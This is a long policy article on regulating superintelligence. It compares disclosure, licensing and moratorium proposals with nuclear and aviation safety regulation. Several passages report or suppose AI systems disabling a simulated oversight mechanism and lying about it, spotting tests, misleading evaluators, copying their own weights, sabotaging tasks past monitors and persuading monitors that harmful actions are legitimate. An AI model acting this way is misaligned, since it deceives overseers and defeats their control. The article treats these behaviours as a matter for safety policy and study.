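# Regulating superintelligence: lessons from high-hazard industries and proposals for an international moratorium

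## What would be regulated, and by what means

Regulating superintelligence means using law, official supervision and treaties to control the development of artificial intelligence (AI) that would be substantially more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks. Such AI does not exist yet, so the proposals would regulate the companies, models and computers that might lead to it. Some proposals borrow from industries in which a single failure can kill many people, such as nuclear power, aviation and chemical manufacturing. Under these, governments would set binding standards, and the most capable systems would need official approval. Under others, states would agree by treaty to stop work towards superintelligence until someone can show that it is safe.

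### Frontier models, AGI and superintelligence

Most existing rules concern frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) defined them as highly capable models that could have abilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon or evading human control. They chose the word "could" because many of the precautions they proposed come before anyone knows what a model can do. They conceded that the definition was too imprecise for a statute and suggested using a very large amount of computation as a first stand-in.

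Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs at about human level across all cognitive work. Researchers disagree about how to test for it, so a law that took effect at "AGI" would have to specify a test. Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, set the bar at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult and gave AI systems the kinds of tests psychologists give people. The systems of 2025 did not pass. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) recounts that they scored well on knowledge but badly on storing long-term memories. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has described AGI more loosely as a system able to do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects both definitions, partly because human cognition is not general either.

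Superintelligence (ASI) lies beyond AGI, but White House texts since 29 September 2026 have used "Super Intelligence" for AI of every kind. On that date President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or SI, in place of "artificial intelligence". According to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026), the order covers letters, websites, reports and policy documents and leaves the legal definition unchanged, though Trump gave the White House science adviser 60 days to draft a new one for Congress. The existing definition, quoted in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026), includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards human-set objectives, so it would cover a spam filter. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which technology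 executives signed the same day as the order, is not an agreement about superintelligence in the usual sense. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has ordered state agencies to keep the old term.

### Training, use and computing power

A frontier model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a huge number of adjustable values called weights, which developers set by training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, divides training into two main stages. In pre-training, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound through the model, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model, often by reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises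 others. Running the trained model is called inference. A company can use a model internally, for its own staff and research, well before releasing it to customers, and a rule that applies only from release would not cover that use.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The table assumes that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a realistic rate for Nvidia's H100. The figures for models are estimates by the research group Epoch AI.

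| Training compute | Time on 10,000 chips | Models between this amount and ten times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | about 3 days | DeepSeek-V2 (1.0 × 10²⁴) |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | about 4 weeks | GPT-4 (2.1 × 10²⁵), Llama 3.1 405B (3.8 × 10²⁵) |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | about 10 months | Grok-3 (4.6 × 10²⁶) |

Legislators favor compute as a measure because a developer can calculate it before anyone has tested the model. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to identify models that pose "systemic risks". By about mid-2025 Epoch AI had found 33 models above that threshold, and it expects any fixed threshold to cover a growing number. Outsiders often have to estimate a model's compute. Where a company publishes too little, Epoch AI may infer the figure from test scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

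Algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that reach the same capability with less computing, causes the opposite problem. On 4 December 2026 Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. McCandlish argued that a threshold of 10²⁶ would miss capable models and had already left the incident involving OpenAI and the model-hosting company Hugging Face outside regulation. Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ instead since June, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) concludes that treaties that rely on monitoring large computing clusters may fail if smaller, unmonitored ones suffice. A reply in the same thread points out that the strongest models may have used more than 10²⁶, since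 the disclosure covered only "most" models.

The leading models of December 2026 work as agents, which plan, use software tools and act for long stretches with little supervision. A year earlier, according to Bengio and colleagues, agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. Now they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has solved famous open problems in mathematics. Anthropic's Mythos, released to a restricted group in April 2026, could find thousands of vulnerabilities in major operating systems on its own, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* documents that AI also does a growing share of the work of building its successors.

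### Loss of control and recursive self-improvement

Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot stop or correct it. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions. The system needs sufficient capabilities, such as hiding what it does, carrying out long plans and copying itself to other machines. It also needs a tendency to use them against human control. Finally, people must have deployed it where it has the opportunity to do so. An agent with access to cloud computing has opportunities that a customer-service chatbot lacks.

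Researchers who expect disaster worry most about propensity. Developers cannot write down everything they want from a model, so they reward outputs that look right, and the model can learn something other than what they intended. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, feedback made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct without making the answers more correct. In another, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. These failures are harmless in a weak system. A system far more capable than its operators, pursuing a goal that nobody chose, would do better at that goal by avoiding correction, and it might be able to. Tests are less reassuring than they once were because models now regularly identify evaluation prompts as tests.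 When researchers told models to reach a goal "at all costs", some disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it.

Other experts think such an outcome is implausible, either because AI systems will never acquire the necessary combination of abilities or because monitoring will expose dangerous behaviour in time. Laboratory evidence up to December 2025 gave them some support, because models that misbehaved usually failed in basic ways or left traces that researchers found. That evidence is weaker now because it predates the agents of 2026. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk*, loss of control will probably emerge gradually, which would leave time for warnings but might also mean that no single moment looked bad enough to act on.

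Recursive self-improvement could shorten that time. In this process, AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the same. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, finds it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of the process if nothing constrains it. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight".

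How fast the loop would run is disputed. Many improvements in method pay off only in large training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives the invented example of a design that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would then gain less than past progress suggests. Davidson accepts the point but guesses that the effect is small. Whether the loop has begun to speed up progress at all is also in doubt. In a November 2026 comment on the forum thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the pseudonymous writer notes that the rate of progress on a composite index of capability roughly doubled once for OpenAI, in 2024, and once for Anthropic, in late 2025. The writer suspects that the second jump came from Anthropic catching up with the training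 technique behind the first, rather than from coding agents, as many people believe.

### Five kinds of rule

Rules for frontier AI fall into five kinds, from weakest to strongest. They differ in who carries the burden of proof and how early they apply.

| Rule | Who must prove what | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The company publishes its safety plans and reports incidents; the authority must prove an omission or falsehood | Mainly around release, sometimes also to use inside the company |
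| Binding safety standard | The company must meet the standard; the authority must prove a breach | Training, internal use or release, as the standard specifies |
| Approval before release | The company must prove to an authority that the model is safe enough | Release; a separate licence can cover training and internal use |
| Limit on pace | The company must prove that it is within the limit and, before going further, that it meets the conditions for the next step | Training and research inside the company |
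| Moratorium | Developers must show that they have stopped; whoever wants to resume must prove that the stated conditions hold | Training and the research leading up to it, before a model exists |

Recent American state laws rely on disclosure. California's S.B. 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, but the companies largely choose the measures in it. Neither law requires outside audits, which Illinois has made mandatory in S.B. 315, according to CSIS.

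Under a binding standard, the authority decides what is safe enough. Anderljung and colleagues suggest that it could publish the names of violators, fine them or shut them out of the market. These penalties come after a breach, and the authority needs good enough tests to prove that one occurred. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues judged that a comprehensive set of such tests did not exist.

An approval requirement puts the burden of proof on the company. If nobody can tell whether a model is dangerous, a company may release it under a safety standard but not under an approval requirement. Drug makers already need approval, but requiring it for frontier models would be a large step because their dangers are usually uncertain. Anderljung and colleagues doubted that control at release would be enough for AI, because thieves can steal a model before then and the developer may already be using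 it internally. They pointed to two American precedents for control during development. Experimental aircraft need a special certificate before test flights, and laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens must register and submit to inspection. They would reserve licences for the riskiest AI work. They worried that rules written too early would be hard to change, that the cost would protect established companies from newcomers, and that the industry would influence regulators who lacked expertise.

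A limit on pace restricts the speed of development but lets it continue. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies adopt "common limits" based partly on how well their models predict text. A company would not cross the next limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. Prediction scores reflect only pre-training, as Kaplan notes, so a limit based on them alone would miss gains from reinforcement learning. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes measuring effort instead. Companies would log all their computing and disclose how they divide it. In one illustration, the share for research on new capabilities drops from 66% to 20%.

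A moratorium forbids an activity until stated conditions are met. Like approval, it puts the burden on the developer, but it binds every developer at once and starts before there is a model to examine. It therefore depends on verification, meaning the parties' checks on one another, and on agreement about who decides whether the conditions have been met. The order of the five is only a rough guide to strictness. For example, an approval office that accepted every application would constrain companies less than a demanding safety standard would.

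### From the pause letter to the end of 2026

On 22 March 2023, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute brought the demand for a halt to a wide public with an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The institute explained in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that the letter did not seek an end to all AI research or the withdrawal of products already on the market. More than 30,000 people signed, including Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The labs did not stop, and Max Tegmark, who organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) that he had never expected them to and that executives were caught in a "race to the bottom". Official control was still taken seriously that year. OpenAI itself advocated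 licences for powerful models, and governments met at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI safety summit.

American policy then turned away from strict regulation. Newsom vetoed California's stricter S.B. 1047 in September 2024, the second Trump administration set about removing obstacles to AI development, and the state laws that passed in 2025 were mainly disclosure laws, even as that year's Statement on Superintelligence called for a prohibition. After Mythos in April 2026, the White House briefly considered government review of the most capable models before release. But in June Trump settled for a voluntary scheme and disclaimed any power to create licensing or preclearance, as Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* explains. People in the industry also began to press for stronger measures. Anthropic's chief executive,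 Dario Amodei, called for coordinated pacing of frontier development, and Pachocki's proposal followed in November. In the first week of December, Senator Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency and urged Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.

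## Nuclear power plants: licences based on calculated risk

In the United States, building or running a commercial nuclear reactor requires a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency. The applicant bears the burden of proof, starting years before any fuel is on the site. Companies traditionally applied for a construction permit and then for an operating licence, but since 1989 they have been able to seek a single combined licence instead. The legal standard is "reasonable assurance of adequate protection". For decades, applicants met it mainly by complying with detailed rules for one technology, the large water-cooled reactor, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024).

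Many of those rules concern design-basis accidents. The applicant must assume that such an accident happens, however unlikely, and show that the plant would withstand it. In the best-known one, the largest cooling pipe breaks. The chain reaction stops, but the fuel keeps producing heat, so emergency pumps must replace the lost water. The applicant must show by calculation that the metal tubes around the fuel will stay below about 1,200°C, even if the plant has lost power from the grid and one further safety component fails. The tubes are also the first of three barriers between the fuel and the public. The second is the steel vessel and pipes that hold the cooling water, and the third is the reinforced-concrete containment building that surrounds them. Emergency plans cover the case in which all three fail.

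This method shows that a plant can survive the accidents on the list, but not how likely other accidents are. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, about half of a reactor core melted after a much smaller fault than a broken main pipe. A relief valve stuck open, and the operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling. The design-basis rules had not required anyone to analyse that combination of mechanical fault and human error.

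### From failure rates to core damage

Probabilistic risk assessment tries to include combinations of faults. It uses the failure rates of a plant's parts to calculate how often the plant will fail badly. Analysts list the events that could start an accident, then draw a fault tree for each safety system that would have to respond. If either of two faults would disable the system, they add the probabilities, which is accurate enough when both are small. If it would take both faults to disable the system, they multiply the probabilities.

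The example below follows one accident, a loss of grid power, at a plant with two emergency diesel generators. The numbers are invented but realistic.

| Event | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One diesel fails when needed | 0.006 (does not start) + 24 hours × 0.001 an hour (stops while running) | 0.03 |
| Both fail, for separate reasons | 0.03 × 0.03 | 0.0009 |
| Both fail, for separate reasons or from a shared cause | 0.0009 + 0.0015 | 0.0024 |
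| The grid fails and so do both diesels | 0.04 a year × 0.0024 | 9.6 × 10⁻⁵ a year |
| Operators do not restore power in time, and the core is damaged | × 0.1 | 9.6 × 10⁻⁶ a year |
| The containment also fails early | × 0.1 | 9.6 × 10⁻⁷ a year |

The shared cause might be bad fuel in both tanks or a maintenance crew making the same mistake on both diesels. It adds more to the risk than the two separate failures do, and leaving it out would give an estimated chance of core damage of 3.6 × 10⁻⁶, too low by a factor of almost three. At Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011, an earthquake cut the grid connection and then a tsunami flooded nearly all the diesels.

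Adding up the results for every other accident, including pipe breaks, fires and earthquakes, gives the plant's core damage frequency. NRC staff compare it with a benchmark of 10⁻⁴, or one event in 10,000 years of running one reactor. For a large early release, meaning a major escape of radioactive material before people nearby can leave, the benchmark is 10⁻⁵. Both benchmarks are working substitutes for goals that the commission adopted in 1986, and neither is a legal limit. Under those goals, nuclear accidents should add no more than 0.1% to a neighbour's other risks of accidental death or fatal cancer. The agency's safety advisers wanted in 1996 to make the core damage figure a fundamental goal, but the staff recommended putting off the decision, according to an NRC staff paper. The industry's research institute, EPRI, has calculated that a plant at the benchmarks would meet the health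 goals by a wide margin.

The figures matter most when an operator wants to change a licensed plant. Under the NRC's guide for such decisions, a change that adds less than 10⁻⁶ a year to the core damage frequency counts as very small. NRC staff will normally consider an increase of up to 10⁻⁵ only if the plant's total stays below 10⁻⁴. A small calculated increase is not enough for approval, because the staff also weigh the remaining safety margins and barriers.

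### The benchmarks and the record

About 440 power reactors operate worldwide. If each had a core damage frequency of 10⁻⁴ per year, one core would be damaged every 23 years on average. Reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so two damaged cores would be expected at that rate. Five cores have been damaged in three accidents: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima, not counting smaller fuel melts in early reactors. If the expected number is two, there is about a one in three chance of at least three independent accidents and about a one in twenty chance of at least five. The Fukushima reactors were not independent, since one tsunami struck them all. The true average may therefore have been close to the benchmark or a few times worse.

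The record is worse for large releases. At a rate of 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, 0.2 would be expected by now, but Chernobyl and Fukushima both released large amounts. But neither plant needed an NRC licence, and many people near Fukushima had left before the worst of the release. American plants have had one meltdown in roughly 5,000 reactor-years, apart from a partial melt in a prototype in 1966. The American record is too short to test a rate of 10⁻⁴, let alone 10⁻⁵.

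After Fukushima, Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016) examined for the NRC why anyone should still model accidents when there are real ones to count. A regulator can use a fault tree to identify which pump to replace at a particular plant, but cannot learn this from five melted cores of several designs. The models are better for ranking weaknesses than for estimating total risk. In 1975 the NRC's first large study estimated the chance of a meltdown at about one in 20,000 per reactor-year. Reviewers found that the study had understated its uncertainty, and the commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary two months before Three Mile Island.

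A later NRC study of five American plants calculated average core damage frequencies from about 4 × 10⁻⁶ at Grand Gulf in Mississippi to about 3 × 10⁻⁴ at Zion in Illinois. The study advised caution about any value below 10⁻⁵, because events missing from the analysis could outweigh those in it. It also listed failures that analysts had recognised less well in 1975, including leaking pump seals and hidden dependencies between systems. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, objected that plant studies considered damage only to the reactor core, although the used fuel in storage pools is also a serious hazard.

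### What a numerical threshold for AI would need

Özcan's *Establishing AI risk thresholds* compares nuclear power, aviation, food and medicines, and finds that governments set the acceptable level of risk in all four. AI companies mostly set their own, usually in words rather than numbers. For example, Anthropic judged that there was a very small but not negligible risk of catastrophe from its model Claude Opus 4.6 helping someone make known chemical or biological weapons. The biosecurity group SecureBio reviewed this rating and agreed. But "very small" has no number attached, so a regulator cannot compare it with a numerical limit.

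Max Tegmark, who organised the 2023 pause letter, suggested in 2025 that AI companies calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that a superintelligence would escape human control. The name refers to the physicist Arthur Compton, who told the writer Pearl Buck that he would have stopped work on the first atomic bomb if the calculated chance of destroying the Earth had been above about three in a million. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has suggested limiting the risk of extinction to roughly one in 100 million a year. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung recommended that companies set risk limits to help decide which model capabilities should trigger precautions. They advised against relying mainly on risk estimates for decisions about particular models, because nobody can yet make those estimates reliably.

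To do so, analysts would first need an AI counterpart to core damage, an event that precedes the disaster and that an inspector could recognise. An agent copying its own weights to an outside server might qualify. They would also need a unit of exposure to replace the reactor-year and, hardest of all to obtain, failure rates for each safeguard. Suppose that an agent attempts sabotage in one of every million tasks, and that two monitors watch it, each missing one attempt in 20. If the monitors err independently, one attempt in 400 succeeds, and a company whose agents carry out 100 million tasks a day would suffer a successful sabotage every four days on average. If both monitors miss the same attempts, it would suffer five a day.

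A capable AI agent might look for a blind spot that its safeguards share, whereas a diesel generator does not look for conditions in which its twin will also fail. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has pointed out that Anthropic's tests missed ways of persuading a monitor that a harmful action was legitimate. Millions of copies of a model also run on the same weights, so they share any flaw. Developers replace their models within months, too soon to collect the decades of operating data that reactor analysts have.

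Without such a calculation, the public debate relies on experts' estimates. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers how likely advanced AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the question's wording. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among specialists on AI risk and 0.38% among "superforecasters", people with strong records on short-range questions.

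A 10% risk spread evenly over a century is about one in 1,000 a year. That is ten times the benchmark for core damage and 100,000 times Russell's ceiling, for a far worse event, since the core damage at Three Mile Island killed nobody directly. But a core damage frequency describes how often a specified reactor would fail over many reactor-years, while an estimate of extinction risk is a degree of belief about a single future that cannot be repeated. Another analyst can check the reactor figure part by part, and an operator can lower it by adding a third diesel generator. The extinction estimate combines guesses about systems that nobody has built with guesses about how governments and companies will behave, and data on component failures could not correct it. Reactor studies also rely on judgement, particularly about human error and rare earthquakes, but others can see where it was used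 and dispute it.

The surveys show that many people who know the technology cannot rule out disaster, which would count against the applicant under a nuclear-style rule. They do not establish that the risk is 10%, and averaging more opinions would not produce an engineering estimate.

### Inspectors inside the plant and the company

A licence is based on documents that may stop matching the plant, so the NRC stations resident inspectors, normally at least two, at every nuclear power plant. They live nearby, can go almost anywhere on the site, watch tests and repairs, and read the operator's fault reports. They check only the safety of American plants, while international inspectors check that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Inspectors may stay at one plant for only about seven years, so that they don't become too close to its staff. The NRC publishes their findings and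 decides whether to withhold trade secrets when a company asks. It can also order a reactor to shut down.

AI companies have no government inspectors of this kind. The nearest equivalent is the embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with long-term access to the company similar to an employee's. Until recently, outsiders mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Such tests also reveal little about how a company uses its models internally or how well it monitors them.

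On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun to give this kind of access to six people from METR. They have company computers, desks and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. According to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), they cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or, in most cases, the internal design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove information in categories fixed in advance, and Anthropic decides what falls into them. METR may tell readers how much access it had and whether it thinks a deletion was justified.

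Anthropic compares its independent evaluators with resident bank examiners rather than nuclear inspectors. A large bank knows more about its own risks than any outsider, so supervisors place staff inside it. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 people assigned to each of the eight largest bank holding companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it lets outsiders see the material and report their conclusions. The comparison is apt in that examiners and evaluators both spend most of their time on records and conversations rather than machinery. But examiners work for the state and have a legal right to see almost any document.

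A month before the terms were public, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Gyges objected that METR has too few staff, is too close to the industry, and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. METR itself has disclosed that some of its people have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of them. The right to publish without a veto partly answers the objection about authority, because the public would see if a company expelled its evaluators, but it does not give METR the power to stop anything.

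The first big test of the redaction rules came within three weeks, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). For that study Anthropic could delete any non-public information, a broader right than the one it had described in October. METR could state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR published a table of what it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing, but they have to take the conclusions largely on trust.

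OpenAI followed on 16 November with four assessors, whose tasks are narrower:

- Apollo Research has six people at the company for four months. They will examine whether training rewards models for undermining their developers' control, whether models attempt it in tests or in internal use, and whether anyone would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far.
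- Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, has six weeks from early December to review the company's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks that this looks much like contract work.

According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company may redact confidential information and ask for a delay before publication, though the details vary by contract. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI must approve the staff that Transluce sends, and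 Transluce may not publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce takes no payment and says its access is not "employee-like".

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had used that phrase in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who objected that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

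| | NRC resident inspectors | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | Federal law | Contract, by the company's choice | Contracts, by the company's choice |
| Access | Nearly the whole plant | Close to that of the company's risk team | Selected models, records and staff |
| Who decides on redactions | The NRC | Anthropic, in categories fixed in advance | OpenAI, for confidential information |
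| Who can delay publication | The NRC | Anthropic has no veto | OpenAI can ask for a delay |
| Power to stop the activity | The NRC can order a shutdown | None | None |

The largest difference is in the last row. Anthropic has promised to propose, by 15 December 2026, how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

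### Whether licensing made nuclear power slow and expensive

Opponents of nuclear-style rules for AI can point to how little the American nuclear industry has built. The American Action Forum, a think tank that favours lighter regulation, points out that the licensing process of 1989 led to only two working reactors in nearly 40 years. Those two, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, cost about $35 billion against an original estimate of $14 billion and started up some seven years late. Building fewer reactors also leads to more deaths if coal supplies the missing electricity. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution since 1971.

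The timing of the delays at Vogtle suggests that licensing was only part of the problem. The NRC licensed the reactors in February 2012, after just under four years, and most of the overrun came afterwards. The builders began with incomplete designs and received faulty prefabricated sections, and Westinghouse, which supplied the reactors, went bankrupt in 2017. The NRC also contributed by rejecting an early design for the building that shields the reactor.

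Research on older plants also finds several causes of rising costs. Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus showed in 2016 that American reactors finished after Three Mile Island cost nearly three times as much as earlier ones. Many were half built when new safety requirements took effect, but interest rates were also high and demand for electricity was growing more slowly. In South Korea, which also licenses its reactors, costs fell over time. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found in 2020 that "soft" costs such as supervising labour accounted for over half of the American increase between 1976 and 1987. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, only partly because of safety rules. Regulation made reactors more expensive, most clearly when the rules changed during construction, but it does not explain the whole increase.

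The US government has nevertheless decided that the rules were too strict. Congress passed the ADVANCE Act in 2024 to speed up licensing, and in May 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14300. According to Power Magazine, the order gave the NRC 18 months to rewrite its regulations and required it to decide on new reactors within 18 months and on the continued operation of old ones within 12. The commission's chairman, Ho Nieh, called the result the most comprehensive redesign in nearly 50 years. Even an 18-month licensing decision would be very slow for AI, since a frontier model may have several successors in that time.

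The main new rule, Part 53, became final in March 2026 and applies to any type of reactor. Designers can use risk analysis to work out many of their own safety requirements instead of following those prescribed by the older rules. The law firm Hogan Lovells expects that applicants will need a defensible safety case (a written argument, with evidence, that the plant is safe enough) and will have to keep its risk analysis up to date for as long as the plant runs. The reform therefore relies more on calculated risk just as the NRC begins to license designs with much less operating history, which makes their failure rates harder to obtain.

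Other changes reduce outside scrutiny. In March the commission approved a reduced programme of routine inspections, according to Nuclear News, and in April it loosened the rules for the hearings that must precede some licences (NRC, *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process*, 2026). The NRC describes the reorganised agency as "built for speed without sacrificing safety". With benchmarks of one core damage event in 10,000 reactor-years, it would take decades of operation to learn from accidents alone whether safety has been sacrificed.

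## Aircraft: certification before flight and investigation after accidents

Airlines operate about 40 million flights a year, so aviation regulators learn from failures far sooner than nuclear regulators can. Before an airliner carries passengers, its manufacturer must prove to a government authority that the design is safe. After a crash, investigators independent of both the manufacturer and that authority work out the cause. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has called for an aviation-style regulator for AI.

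### From application to grounding

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft designs. It first sets the certification basis, the list of rules a particular design must meet. Most are standing rules for all airliners. When a design has a feature that those rules do not cover, the FAA writes special conditions for it, as it did for the lithium batteries of the Boeing 787.

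The manufacturer then chooses a means of compliance for each rule, such as a calculation, a laboratory test, a flight test or experience with similar aircraft. The FAA publishes methods it will accept, but manufacturers may propose others. The FAA's guide to assessing aircraft systems, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), advises manufacturers to seek the agency's agreement early. Engineers then load the wings to one and a half times the greatest load they expect in service, and FAA pilots fly the aircraft. If the evidence satisfies the FAA, it issues a type certificate for the design.

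The manufacturer needs a separate production approval, which requires showing that it can build every aircraft to the certified design. Each aircraft also gets its own airworthiness certificate. Manufacturers and airlines must then report certain failures for as long as the type flies, and the FAA can order owners to inspect or modify their aircraft, or ground a whole type. In 2013 it grounded the 787 for three months after two of the batteries overheated despite the special conditions.

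An AI regulator that copied this process would authorise a large training run before it began. While the model trained, the regulator and the company would agree on requirements and on experiments to test them, and a model that passed would receive a permit listing its allowed uses. The certification basis would be the hardest to copy, because the FAA's rules grew out of decades of accidents and nobody has a comparable list of what a frontier model must be unable to do.

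### Where "one in a billion" comes from

If the failure of a system could destroy an aircraft, the manufacturer normally has to show that the average probability is no more than about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. British officials worked out this limit in the 1960s while certifying Concorde, the supersonic airliner. The FAA guide gives their reasoning:

| Step | Calculation | Result per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
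| Severe accidents from all causes | Rough estimate at the time | 10⁻⁶ |
| Severe accidents due to aircraft systems | One tenth of the total | 10⁻⁷ |
| Each catastrophic failure condition | Shared equally among 100 | 10⁻⁹ |

A failure condition is an effect on the aircraft, such as the loss of all hydraulic power, whatever combination of faults produces it. The figure of 100 was an assumption, so engineers did not have to add up every hazard on the aircraft, which would have been nearly impossible.

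Suppose 5,000 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 25 years, or 375 million hours in all. A failure condition at the limit would have about a one in three chance of occurring at least once. A hundred such conditions would cause, on average, 37 or 38 accidents. Real aircraft do much better. The airlines' association IATA counted seven fatal accidents from all causes in 2024. The FAA guide warns that its probabilities are not targets for the accident rate, and that meeting them is not enough if experience suggests the failure can happen.

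The limits are looser for less severe failures. A "hazardous" failure, which might kill a few people, may have a probability of up to about 10⁻⁷ per flight hour, and a "major" one, which makes the crew's work significantly harder, up to about 10⁻⁵. The rules also require that no single fault can cause a catastrophic failure, however reliable the part. The numerical limits apply only to hazards with usable statistics. Unlike failures from wear, programming errors do not occur at a steady rate, so for complex software the authorities rely largely on a disciplined process of specification, review and testing. So even under aviation rules, a neural network would not be certified on the basis of a calculated failure rate.

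### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA has never had enough engineers to check everything itself, so it lets some of the manufacturers' employees do checks on its behalf. An FAA office of around 45 people oversaw about 1,500 of these employees at Boeing. In an internal survey in 2016, 39% of those who replied reported undue pressure, according to the House transportation committee's 2020 investigation.

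The 737 MAX was a new version of an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967. Its larger engines changed how it handled, and Boeing compensated with software called MCAS that could push the nose down. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. Boeing assumed that pilots would correct an MCAS malfunction within about four seconds and therefore rated such a malfunction as hazardous at worst, so the rule against catastrophic single faults did not apply. In a simulator, one Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond. Boeing considered the result catastrophic but did not tell the FAA. Boeing also made MCAS about four times as powerful during development, and key FAA officials did not know. Pilots' manuals did not describe MCAS.

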